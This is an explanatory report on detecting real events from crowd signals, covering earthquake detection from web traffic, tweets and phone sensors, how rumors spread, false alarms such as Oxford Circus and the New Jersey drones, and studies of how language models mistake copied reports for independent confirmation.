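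About 80% of LastQuake users share their location with the app, but website visits and tweets give less precise locations. *Accurate Locations of Felt Earthquakes Using Crowdsource Detections* (Bondár, Steed and colleagues, 2020) found that the center of a surge in visits or tweets often falls on a big city, such as Istanbul or Milan, regardless of where the earthquake was. Earle and colleagues had expected errors in tweet locations to average out because the errors had no common direction, but averaging does not remove the bias toward cities because many reports share it.

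The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) uses a surge in tweets or website traffic only as a reason to check seismic data. Its software collects the times at which seismic waves reached stations in the wider region and keeps those that fit a single earthquake near the place and time of the surge. It calculates a location, then repeats the process as more data comes in. For a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in central Italy in 2016, website traffic pointed to a spot about 450 km from the epicenter, but the first calculation gave a location very close to the final one.

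A surge helps because it is evidence that an earthquake is likely before the software examines any instrument. GEOFON, the seismic network that supplies the data, normally requires 30 wave arrivals before it publishes a location automatically, since random signals can occasionally resemble an earthquake. About 85% of the surges had a known seismic cause, which puts the odds of an earthquake near 6 to 1, so the software needs fewer arrivals to confirm one. The two kinds of evidence also fail for different reasons. For example, a television program can cause a surge but does not disturb seismometers.

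In 2019, Steed and colleagues published a test of this method in *Science Advances*. They replayed 2,590 surges from 2016 and 2017, giving the software only the data that would have been available at each moment. Of these surges, 370 were false or had no known seismic explanation. The rest came from 1,536 earthquakes, many of which set off more than one detector.

The software located 735 of the earthquakes well enough to publish, half of them within 103 seconds. Among earthquakes that GEOFON also located within ten minutes, the typical result came 76 seconds before GEOFON's and 271 seconds before EMSC's usual publication. About 89% of the locations were within 50 km of the one EMSC eventually published.

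Only four false surges led the software to identify an earthquake that hadn't happened. Steed and colleagues give this as 0.15% of all surges, but only the 370 unexplained surges could have produced such an error, so the more relevant rate is about 1%, which is still very low. MIT Technology Review's *Crowdsourced reports could save lives when the next earthquake hits* (2019) described the improvement as a rise in accuracy from 85% to 97%. The two percentages don't seem to measure the same thing, because 97% is also the share of published locations within 100 km of EMSC's.

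The method failed to confirm more than half of the real earthquakes, usually because too few stations were nearby. Steed and colleagues therefore cautioned that an unconfirmed surge is not necessarily false. An assistant would be ignoring this warning if it denied that an explosion had happened because its search found no corroboration.

In a later trial, tweets were the least useful starting point for locating earthquakes. Bondár and colleagues applied stricter publication rules to detections from late 2019 that had produced some location. Among these, 60% of detections from website visits passed, compared with 56% from app launches and 37% from tweets. The USGS connected its seismic processing to tweets and EMSC's web traffic in a similar way. In 95% of cases, the crowd-sourced signal arrived before the instruments had enough data, according to USGS's *Crowd-Sourced Earthquake Detections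 Integrated into Seismic Processing Completed*.

### A boom that nobody confirmed

EMSC also used a check that needed no instruments. It could detect an event within two minutes from a surge in web traffic or tweets, but it required three completed witness questionnaires to validate the event. Akpan (2015), in *This app spots earthquakes before seismic reports*, describes a case from April 2014, when a sonic boom from a Navy exercise rattled homes along the California coast. People rushed to the website and posted on social media, as they would after an earthquake, but the completed questionnaires did not come in, so EMSC did not treat the surge as an earthquake.

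The rule works by requiring completed questionnaires, which provide a different kind of evidence than visits to the site. Visitors are only wondering what happened, but to complete the questionnaire they have to choose from pictures of what shaking does at each level of intensity, and their phone or browser supplies a location. People who heard a bang may have found no picture that matched, although Akpan does not report why they did not finish the questionnaire.

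Relying on the number three would be risky. Many residents submitted felt reports after the New England meteor, and EMSC's rule could well have accepted a similar response as a sign of an earthquake. The content of the answers protects against that mistake better than the number of people who answer. In the case of the explosion, an assistant that received a burst of questions could ask some of the users for details before saying that anything had happened.

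### After Twitter restricted its data

When Earle and colleagues built their detector, anyone could search and download recent tweets for free. Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023, and all the tweet detection results described above are from before then.

In 2021, EMSC still listed the USGS tweet detector alongside its own website and app detectors, in Bossu, Böse and colleagues' slides *The Scientific Value of Crowdsourced Data in Seismology*. A more recent EMSC poster, with figures for 2024, mentions only website visits and app use. This suggests that EMSC now relies little on tweets, but it gives the two sources as examples and does not say that tweet detection has ended.

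Losing access to tweets may not have hurt EMSC's detection much, given how tweets performed in 2019. According to the poster, detections still typically take 10 to 90 seconds and usually come before seismic detections. EMSC collected 270,000 felt reports for 2,736 earthquakes in 2024. It owns its website and app, so no other company can cut off its access to their data. An assistant's provider likewise controls access to its own conversations, and Grok can still search posts on X because one company controls both.

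### Phones that detect shaking themselves

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phone sensors instead of people's reports. Phones contain an accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the display when someone turns the phone, and it can detect the first, faster waves of an earthquake. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, explains that when a stationary phone detects these waves, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google. A server compares signals from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then warns people whom the stronger waves have not yet reached.

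The system works because phone and internet signals travel faster than seismic waves, but it may give people only a few seconds to act. One of its developers stressed to Harvard EPS (2026) that the system does not predict earthquakes.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years, with alerts in 98 countries. By July 2025, Google had sent alerts for over 2,000 earthquakes. The median error in its first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25, which is similar to the error of established seismic networks.

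Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) reports only "a handful" of false alerts in the first few years. A phone can shake for many reasons other than an earthquake. Comparing many phones rules out most of these, because people in different homes do not drop their phones at the same moment. The comparison is less effective against disturbances that affect many phones together, and against errors in the system itself. Such an error probably caused the false alert in Cuba.

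*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied the magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Marmara Ereğlisi, Türkiye, in 2025. Android's alert system detected it after 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million people, with 90% true positives and 99% precision. Since the earthquake was real, these figures don't measure how often the system reports an earthquake that didn't happen.

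Google also asked people what they thought of the alerts. Of the more than 1.5 million who responded, 85% called them "very helpful". But 79% of those who received an alert and felt no shaking also said this, so the ratings are a poor guide to what happened, as is a thumbs-down on an assistant's answer. The answers about shaking were more informative, because people who received the stronger type of alert were much more likely to report strong shaking.

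## How do false reports multiply without coordination?

False reports can multiply even when nobody lies or organizes them. Sometimes many people retell a claim that started with one person. Other times, many people separately make the same mistake because the same circumstances mislead them. Either way, an assistant would see a sudden rise in similar messages. Asking "Where did you hear that?" helps detect retelling, but not a shared mistake, because each person can truthfully answer that they saw or heard it themselves.

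### True and false rumors on Twitter

A rumor cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from one person's unconfirmed claim. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 cascades spread by about 3 million people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They found these cascades by looking for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes, then tracing each reply to the tweet it answered and collecting that tweet's retweets. They classified each claim as true, false or mixed based on the fact-checkers' verdicts, which agreed 95% to 98% of the time.

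True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Popular accounts don't explain the difference, because the people who spread false claims had fewer followers than those who spread true ones. After adjusting for this and other account characteristics, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Automated accounts sped up true and false claims about equally.

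A moderate increase in how often people pass on a claim can greatly increase its reach. Suppose each person who shares a true claim prompts an average of 0.5 further shares. The average cascade then involves 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 people. If a false claim prompts 70% more, or 0.85 shares per person, the average rises to 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 people.

The false claims were also more novel. They differed more from what users had seen on Twitter over the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that novelty causes the retweets. If it does contribute, people will pass on reports that would be important if true before checking them. The difference between true and false claims was largest for politics and smaller for terrorism and natural disasters, which are closer to what users might report to an assistant during an emergency.

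Fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, so their true claims may not be typical of true news. To test this, three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. Those cascades still came from a program that looks for rumors, so the comparison provides little evidence about routine true reports like "the power is out on my street."

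An assistant should count how many times a rumor started separately. Each original tweet and its retweets form one cascade, so a claim that ten people tweet separately has ten cascades, while a claim that one person tweets and 50,000 retweet has one. In the Twitter data, a larger share of true rumors than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. Even counting cascades can overstate the evidence, though, because people who tweet separately may have watched the same broadcast.

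### Comparing cascades of the same size

False cascades also had longer chains of retweets than true ones and spread more widely at each step. Large cascades tend to be both longer and broader than small ones, however, and when Juul and Ugander (2021) matched true and false cascades from the same data by size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape disappeared almost entirely. This weakens the case that a program could recognize a false rumor from the shape of its spread.

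False claims do spread to more people than true ones. According to Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but true and false stories that reach 100 people spread in similar ways.

A set of slides by Juul, Strogatz and Ugander, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why this could happen. In a standard epidemic model, a cascade of four people involves three transmissions, and all four people eventually stop spreading the claim. A more infectious claim is more likely to reach four people. But the cascade's shape, such as whether one person told the other three or each person told the next, depends on the order of those events and who passes the claim to whom, and infectiousness affects neither. So among cascades of the same size, the shape gives no further information about how infectious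 the claim was.

True and false rumors may still differ at the level of individual retweets. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analyzed these instead of whole cascades. It found that, even after controlling for cascade size, retweets of false rumors drew more retweets of their own than retweets of true ones did. This difference was larger further along the chain and shrank as the rumor aged.

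An assistant would have trouble using such a pattern today. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that X, Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon attribute every reshare to the original poster. If Ana's post reaches Carla through Ben, the data shows only that Carla reshared Ana's post, not that she found it through Ben. An assistant can still see that both reshares come from Ana's post, unless Ben retypes the claim in his own words.

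Cascade size isn't a reliable clue either. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found that true rumors on Facebook averaged 163 shares per upload and false ones 108. Vosoughi and colleagues replied that this sample was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that X posts labeled misleading by community notes received 37% fewer retweets than posts deemed not misleading. That difference could partly reflect the notes themselves, or which posts people choose to write notes about. Whether true or false posts spread more depends on the platform and how researchers pick the posts, so an assistant should not treat a high repost count as evidence for or against a claim.

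### What happens after a correction

Friggeri and colleagues, at Facebook and Stanford University, could reconstruct who had passed each rumor to whom. They identified rumors by finding comments that linked to Snopes. Their sample from July and August 2013 contained 16,672 photo cascades totaling more than 62 million shares. Large cascades were more likely to attract a Snopes link, so the sample overrepresents them.

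People who had reshared a false rumor were 4.4 times as likely to delete it if someone had commented with a Snopes link. But 51.9% of the reshares of false rumors came after the first such link. For rumors that were partly true or undetermined, the figure was 59.4%. A comment on one person's copy doesn't warn people who see another copy, and some people who could have seen the comment probably never read it. One false rumor, about how to recognize a two-way mirror, was shared 140,331 times and drew 1,346 comments that mentioned Snopes.

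Old rumors also came back. One chain message said that a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays happens once every 823 years and brings money to those who pass the message on. Such months occur about once a year. The message almost disappeared for long periods, then surged again with a new month in the text. An assistant that sees a surge of reports therefore also has to consider that they might describe something old or something that was never true.

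Corrections are now more visible because X's community notes appear on the post itself. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened to each of these without the note, the researchers combined posts without a displayed note into a comparison that had grown in the same way until the note appeared.

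A note reduced later reposts by 46.1%, but it reduced total reposts over the post's lifetime by only 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note, so about three-quarters had already happened when it appeared.

Estimates of how well notes work vary. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one group of researchers who first reported that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and later found no effect on engagement. Even if the larger estimate is right, a note can only slow a post's spread once the note appears, and there will usually be no notes in the first minutes of a breaking event.

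### Does the crowd signal doubt?

If people who repeat a false rumor also tend to question it, an assistant could use their doubt as a warning before any official correction. A 2010 study by Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo of tweets about the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck Chile on February 27 that year seemed to support this. *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013) summarizes the study. The researchers chose seven claims that reliable sources had confirmed and seven that had proved false, and sorted the unique tweets about each claim by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned it.

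| Claim | Affirmed | Denied | Questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven true claims | 1,123 | 4 | 30 |
| All seven false claims | 502 | 836 | 216 |
| False claims except the Valparaíso tsunami warning | 457 | 231 | 189 |
| Looting of a supermarket in Concepción (true) | 149 | 0 | 2 |
| Looting in parts of Santiago (false) | 218 | 2 | 20 |

Denials made up 0.3% of these tweets about the true claims and 53.8% of those about the false ones. But 605 of the 836 denials concerned a single rumor, a tsunami warning in Valparaíso. Without that rumor, denials fall to about 26% of the tweets about false claims, and more than half of those tweets affirm the claims.

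The false rumor of looting in Santiago shows how the signal can fail. Real looting in Concepción made the rumor plausible, and 91% of the tweets about the rumor affirmed it. An assistant could correctly have inferred that people were reporting looting in Santiago, but not that it had happened. Questions were about six times as common as for the Concepción report, which might have been a faint warning, but the comparison is fragile because the Concepción report drew only two questions.

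Twitter users also quickly and correctly reported a tsunami in the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, which the government at first did not acknowledge. The tsunami was among the most devastating effects of the earthquake. An assistant that waited for official confirmation would have failed the people there, and one that took the official position as proof would have denied that there was a tsunami.

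The Chilean totals also combine denials that came before an official correction with those that came after it, and only the earlier ones could warn an assistant. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction, using tweets collected during nine news events, including the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Journalists on the team identified the rumors afterward, once people broadly agreed on the facts, and where possible marked the tweet that settled each one. Other people then labeled the 4,842 tweets in 330 conversations. Of these conversations, 159 were about true rumors, 68 about false ones and 103 about rumors that remained unverified.

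Before a rumor was settled, people tended to support it whether it was true or false. Support was slightly higher for true rumors, a statistically significant difference. Once a tweet settled the matter, support fell for both kinds. Denials outnumbered supporting tweets only for false rumors that someone had already debunked. Some true rumors also drew more denials after confirmation than before, perhaps because believers no longer saw a need to argue and skeptics went on posting. Since doubt mostly appeared after a rumor was settled, it would have been little help to an assistant trying to judge the rumor before then.

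Other signs an assistant might look for were no better at separating true rumors from false ones. While the typical false rumor was unresolved, about 89% of the tweets that did more than comment offered some kind of evidence, compared with 85% for true rumors. Users with a high ratio of followers to accounts followed, mostly news organizations, tended to support both true and false rumors. Early tweets supporting an unresolved rumor got the most retweets, and denials got the fewest.

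Events vary a lot, though. Zubiaga and colleagues cite research on three false rumors after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which supporting tweets outnumbered denials by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1.

The time a rumor took to settle was more informative. The median true rumor was settled in about two hours, and the median false one took more than 14, probably because it is harder to show that something did not happen. Suppose that 20% of true rumors and 80% of false ones are still unsettled after five hours. The odds that an unsettled rumor is true are then a quarter of what they were at the start. This doesn't help in the first three minutes after an explosion, and it would mislead an assistant about a real event in a place that no reporter can reach.

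People on X now express doubt about a post by asking Grok to check it. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined two months of posts that users had asked Grok to check and found that about half were accurate. Of the 4,530 posts about war and geopolitics, 50.8% were accurate, and X had displayed a community note on only 3.0%. An assistant that treated every such request as a sign that the post was false would be wrong about half the time.

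The requests can still be evidence that a post is false. If 90% of all comparable posts are accurate, a request for a check raises the odds that a post is false from 1:9 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of nine. If only half are accurate, the ratio is one and the request adds no evidence. People also make many such requests after a surprising true event, as they did after the attack at Bondi Beach.

Newer research looks for subtler signals in the replies. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) scores both how many replies are of each kind and which kinds tend to follow which, and looks for patterns that differ between true and false content. It describes this aim as narrower than deciding which rumors are true.

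None of these signals would exist in private conversations with an assistant, where users can neither copy nor correct each other's messages. If one of the forty people who reported an explosion knows it was a demolition, the other thirty-nine will not find out unless the assistant asks that person and passes the answer on.

### Gunfire that nobody fired at Oxford Circus

Sincere, firsthand reports from many places at once can still be wrong. At 4:38 p.m. on November 24, 2017, London's Metropolitan Police began receiving emergency calls about shots at several locations on Oxford Street and in Oxford Circus Underground station. It was Black Friday, and the area was full of shoppers. Armed officers responded as if to a terrorist attack but found no gunman, no gunshot wounds and no evidence of gunfire. The police ended the operation about an hour and a half after the first calls.

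British Transport Police believed that an altercation between two men on a platform had started the panic. People ran, and others saw them and concluded that there was something to run from. The London Ambulance Service treated 16 people hurt in the rush. The singer Olly Murs, who was inside the department store Selfridges, spread the mistake further by telling his millions of Twitter followers that there had been gunshots.

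There had been several terrorist attacks in Britain that year, including one on an Underground train in September. This made another attack easier for both callers and police to believe. It probably also lowered the value of each call as evidence, since frightened people are more likely to mistake a bang or a running crowd for a sign of gunfire.

An assistant receiving messages from Oxford Street could have correctly concluded that many people were reporting gunfire and that something had happened, because crowds really were fleeing. It would have been wrong to conclude that someone had fired a gun. The number of messages would not have helped much, because a stampede and a shooting can both produce hundreds of them.

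The range of locations could also have misled an assistant. Matching calls from a platform and from shops along the street would normally suggest separate observations, but here the running crowd spread the mistake from one place to the next. It would have been more useful to ask people whether they had seen a weapon or an injured person, or had only heard a bang and seen others run. If almost everyone had given the second answer, the assistant would have had reason to doubt the reports, but not to tell anyone that the street was safe, since most people who flee a real shooting never see the gunman either.

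### Five thousand drone sightings

The Oxford Circus mistake lasted less than two hours, but one in New Jersey went on for weeks. In November and December 2024, people there and in neighboring states reported mysterious drones at night. On December 16, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of Defense said in a joint statement that the FBI had received tips about more than 5,000 sightings in a few weeks, and that these had produced about 100 leads.

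So only about one tip in fifty gave investigators a lead, and even those leads were not confirmed sightings of anything unusual. The agencies found nothing anomalous and concluded that people had seen lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars. The drones belonged to businesses, hobbyists and police. An FBI official told reporters that the sightings were most concentrated along the approach paths to the region's busy airports.

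Reports can rise this sharply without anything new appearing in the sky. Suppose that on an ordinary night, one in a million of New Jersey's roughly 9.5 million residents reports an airplane or a star as a suspicious drone. That is about ten reports. If news coverage leads fifty times as many people to look up and report what they see, there will be about 475 reports a night, or more than 5,000 in eleven days.

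This is a problem for any detector that compares the current rate of reports with the usual one, because attention had raised the rate far above normal. Detectors like the one for earthquake tweets partly avoid the problem by looking for sudden increases and ignoring slow ones. An assistant could also check whether the reports started before or after the first news story, and whether a known flight was overhead at the time and place of each sighting.

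The mistake in a false drone report depends on what the person saw. Someone who mistook a star for a drone was wrong about the object itself, while someone who saw a hobbyist's drone was wrong only if they thought it was sinister. In January 2025, the White House press secretary said that the FAA had authorized the drones flying over New Jersey in large numbers, for research and other reasons, and that curiosity had made the situation worse. An assistant would therefore have been wrong to tell every user that there were no drones, and also wrong to announce a mysterious fleet.

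### Real failures with the wrong cause

People can also be right that something has failed but wrong about which system failed. On February 22, 2024, AT&T's mobile network went down across the United States after the company made a configuration error while changing the network. According to the Federal Communications Commission's report, the outage lasted at least 12 hours, affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to the emergency number 911.

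Customers of Verizon and T-Mobile reported outages too, although both companies said their networks were working normally. T-Mobile said the reports on Downdetector, a website that counts users' complaints about services, probably came from its customers trying to reach people on other networks. People whose calls to AT&T customers fail can't easily tell which network is at fault, and many will blame their own carrier.

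An assistant that saw reports about all three carriers might have concluded that the whole country's phone system was failing. It would have been right that people were reporting failed calls and that the calls had failed, but wrong about the cause. AT&T had to publicly rule out a cyberattack that day, because a failure of several carriers at once would have made an attack seem more likely.

More reports from T-Mobile customers would not have corrected this error, because they all had the same cause. An assistant could compare which calls fail. If T-Mobile customers can reach each other but not people on AT&T, the fault is almost certainly on AT&T's side. The assistant could also ask whether the user's phone shows a signal, since many AT&T phones had lost theirs and displayed only "SOS."

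People can make a similar mistake about real failures by assuming, without evidence, that they share a cause. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the FAA led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the cluster had drawn attention to AI as a possible cause. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

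Clusters like this also happen by chance. If large outages occur independently at an average of two a week, about one week in 19 will have five or more. If the average is one a week, about one week in 270 will. So how unusual five in a week is depends on the usual rate and on what people count as a large outage, which they often decide after noticing the cluster.

There was an indirect connection to AI, however. Organizations are rushing to fix software flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such work. An assistant could have confirmed each outage separately and said that nobody had found a common cause. Telling users that AI caused the outages would have gone well beyond the evidence, but it would also have been wrong to say that AI had nothing to do with any of them.

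## Can language models tell independent reports from copies?

Suppose two people tell an assistant, in the same words, that they felt an explosion. Each may be reporting what they felt, or the second may be repeating the first. The assistant should be more confident that there was an explosion if the reports are independent, but it cannot tell from the text whether they are, because the messages are identical either way.

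Bara turned this problem into a theorem. Suppose that an explosion is as likely as not before anyone reports one, and that each report is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, two reports of an explosion leave its probability at 70%, just as one would. If the reports are independent, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

An assistant that sees only the reports gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The safest answer is about 77%, halfway between the two correct ones. It is off by about seven percentage points in each case, and any other answer would be further off in one of them. Knowing how accurate the reports are doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes the assistant knows this.

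An assistant that knew how often such pairs of messages are copies could choose an answer that was right on average, but it would have to learn that frequency from something other than the two messages.

Bara also gives an exact definition of a report that adds nothing. Call the truth about the event Θ, the reports already received R, and the new report Z. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

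The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. It is zero when a person with no knowledge of their own retells an earlier report, however freely they reword it, but normally above zero when a second witness happens to use the same words as the first.

Retellings of one piece of evidence, such as reports from people who watched the same video, cannot together contain more information about the event than the evidence itself. The first few may still be useful, because each can mention a detail that the others missed.

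### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested what happens when a system ignores this limit. A small Claude model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's sales and described those of two others indirectly, for example as a percentage of the first. The model had to work out the total, which the memo never stated. The memo's figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so even a model that read the memo perfectly would get a somewhat wrong total.

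A formula then combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so in only 26.3%. Each added estimate narrowed the range, but the error in the memo stayed the same. The formula produced these ranges, so the result doesn't show how confident the model itself would have been.

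The failure disappeared when the estimates came from different memos. The range contained the truth 40.0% of the time with 16 estimates from one memo, and 92.7% of the time with 16 estimates from 16 memos.

A second formula, which accounted for estimates that shared a memo, did much better. Its ranges still contained the truth only 85% of the time in the worst case, because it treated the model's errors on each reading as independent. In fact, the model's errors on the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72, and averaging 32 readings reduced the variance of the estimate by only 18% compared with one reading. After Bara corrected for this too, the ranges contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time. An assistant that has several copies of one model assess the same video should therefore expect them to agree, and give that agreement little weight.

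A common defense against counting copies as separate reports is to group similar texts and count each group once. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by comparing the explanations given with their estimates. Each case had four reports, based on either one memo or four. A template supplied explanations in similar or different vocabulary without changing the estimates. The number of groups the program found changed by 1.4 on average when the vocabulary changed, and by 0.04 when the number of memos went from one to four.

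At Bara's chosen similarity threshold, the program merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but used similar vocabulary. It separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but used different vocabulary, and no other threshold kept both errors low. The test shows how easily rewording can defeat this kind of program. It doesn't show that similarity is useless as a clue, because the test deliberately used pairs whose wording was misleading about their origin.

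### Three reprints about an invented person

Bara used formulas to combine the reports. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how language models combine reports without being given a formula. This matters for news because outlets often copy each other. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, a program found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many articles' copies were not in the sample. Most of the copies were news agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

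The researchers then asked four models to judge claims about invented people, based on reports from invented outlets. They ran two small models themselves, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are well behind the best current models. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 claims that the researchers had designated as false.

| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
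|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
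| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models accepted at most 1% of these claims when they saw no reports. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which is unsurprising, since the reports were their only evidence. The percentages therefore measure how easily reports persuade a model and are a poor measure of its ability to detect lies.

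Adding two reprints to the original report led Llama 3.2 and phi4 to accept most of the claims. When Metales and colleagues also allowed the answer "Unsure", phi4 chose it for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three identical ones. So the copies led phi4 to accept claims it had been unsure about, even when it didn't have to choose between true and false.

Telling these two models that the reports shared a source made no significant difference, but changing the outlets did. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the variety of outlet names, which an attacker can easily invent.

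Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more sensitive to how similar the reports were. It accepted claims more often with three identical reports than with one, but the difference was small enough to be chance. When the three reports used different words, it accepted every claim. Different wording is a reasonable sign of separate reporting, but anyone can use a language model to produce it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also discounted the reports in response to the note about a shared source, but it discounted them too much. Three copies of one report are as strong evidence as the report itself, so it should have accepted about 64% of the claims. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected the true claims about invented people. When it could answer "Unsure", it always did. That answer is defensible for an unsupported claim, but the model still gave three copies less weight than one report.

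A false note stating that the copies were independent did not significantly increase any model's acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore responded to notes that cast doubt on the reports but not to the one that supported them. This pattern helps it reject false events, but can also lead it to reject real ones. If a system wrongly labeled forty firsthand reports of an explosion as copies of one post, a model like this might reject all of them.

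More copies did not always make a model more likely to accept a claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten identical reports than after three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and phi4 were also less likely to accept identical copies when the researchers attributed them to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that the models might have treated identical text from three rival organizations as suspicious.

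The test also included claims that contradicted the models' existing knowledge. These are more like news of a president's capture than claims about an unknown person's birthplace are. Without reports, phi4 accepted 5% of true updates to known facts and 7% of false ones. After three identical reports, it accepted 20% of the true updates and 24% of the false ones, so repetition increased its acceptance of both by about the same amount.

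### Removing the copies first

If a note can't reliably stop a model from counting copies, a system can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues grouped each report with its apparent copies into a chain and showed the model only the earliest report from each chain.

Finding the copies was the difficult part. A program that looked for shared runs of words detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had rewritten.

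The researchers therefore added a second test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. If more than 60% of these items in a later article had already appeared in an earlier one, the program treated the later article as a copy. The idea is that a reporter who works independently usually finds something new, such as another witness. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. But it caught only 17% of journalists' own rewrites of press releases and agency stories, because journalists usually add details of their own.

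The researchers then inserted short claims into 15,084 real articles and had phi4 and Llama 3.2 judge them, first with all the reports and then with one report per chain.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
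| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two sources that had coordinated | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Removing copies made both models accept far fewer copied lies. The result for reprints looks somewhat better than it should, because the researchers had used the same copy-removal program to find the chains of reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem.

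Removing copies led models to accept fewer true claims, and the size of the drop depended on how much the model relied on repetition. The drop was 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but 10 points for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also increased Llama's acceptance of true claims. Removing copies also does little for a model that accepts the first report it receives. In an earlier simulation, it only reduced the share of copied lies that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 75% to 65%.

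A few undetected copies can undo much of the benefit. If a program catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so a rule that accepts any claim with two apparent sources fails more often as an attacker sends more copies. In practice, the program's misses were concentrated in a few groups of rewrites, so this was less of a problem than it would be if misses were independent.

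Removing copies made almost no difference when two sources had agreed on a lie and each written its own report, because neither report was a copy. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources accepted 99% of these lies. Metales and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved and suggest looking for evidence outside the articles, such as who owns the outlets and when each published.

The test based on names and numbers would also work badly on eyewitness messages. "I just felt an explosion" contains no names, numbers or quotations. The program counts a later report without any such details as a copy, so if forty people each sent that sentence, it would count them as one report.

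### When counting each source once makes things worse

Shao and colleagues measured how much evidence is lost by treating separate witnesses as copies. They tested newer models on problems with an exact correct answer, using the same kind of reports as in their calculation of what agreeing reports are worth. Each is a yes-or-no report that is right 65% of the time. Each problem gives the model three reports from each of two sources, along with the probability that the claim was true before any reports came in.

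The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. At a correlation of 1, all three reports repeat the source's answer, right or wrong. At 0, they share a source label but their errors are independent, like reports from three people in one building who each felt the blast themselves. The prompt included the correlation, the accuracy of the reports and how the reports came about, so the correct probability could be calculated with Bayes' rule.

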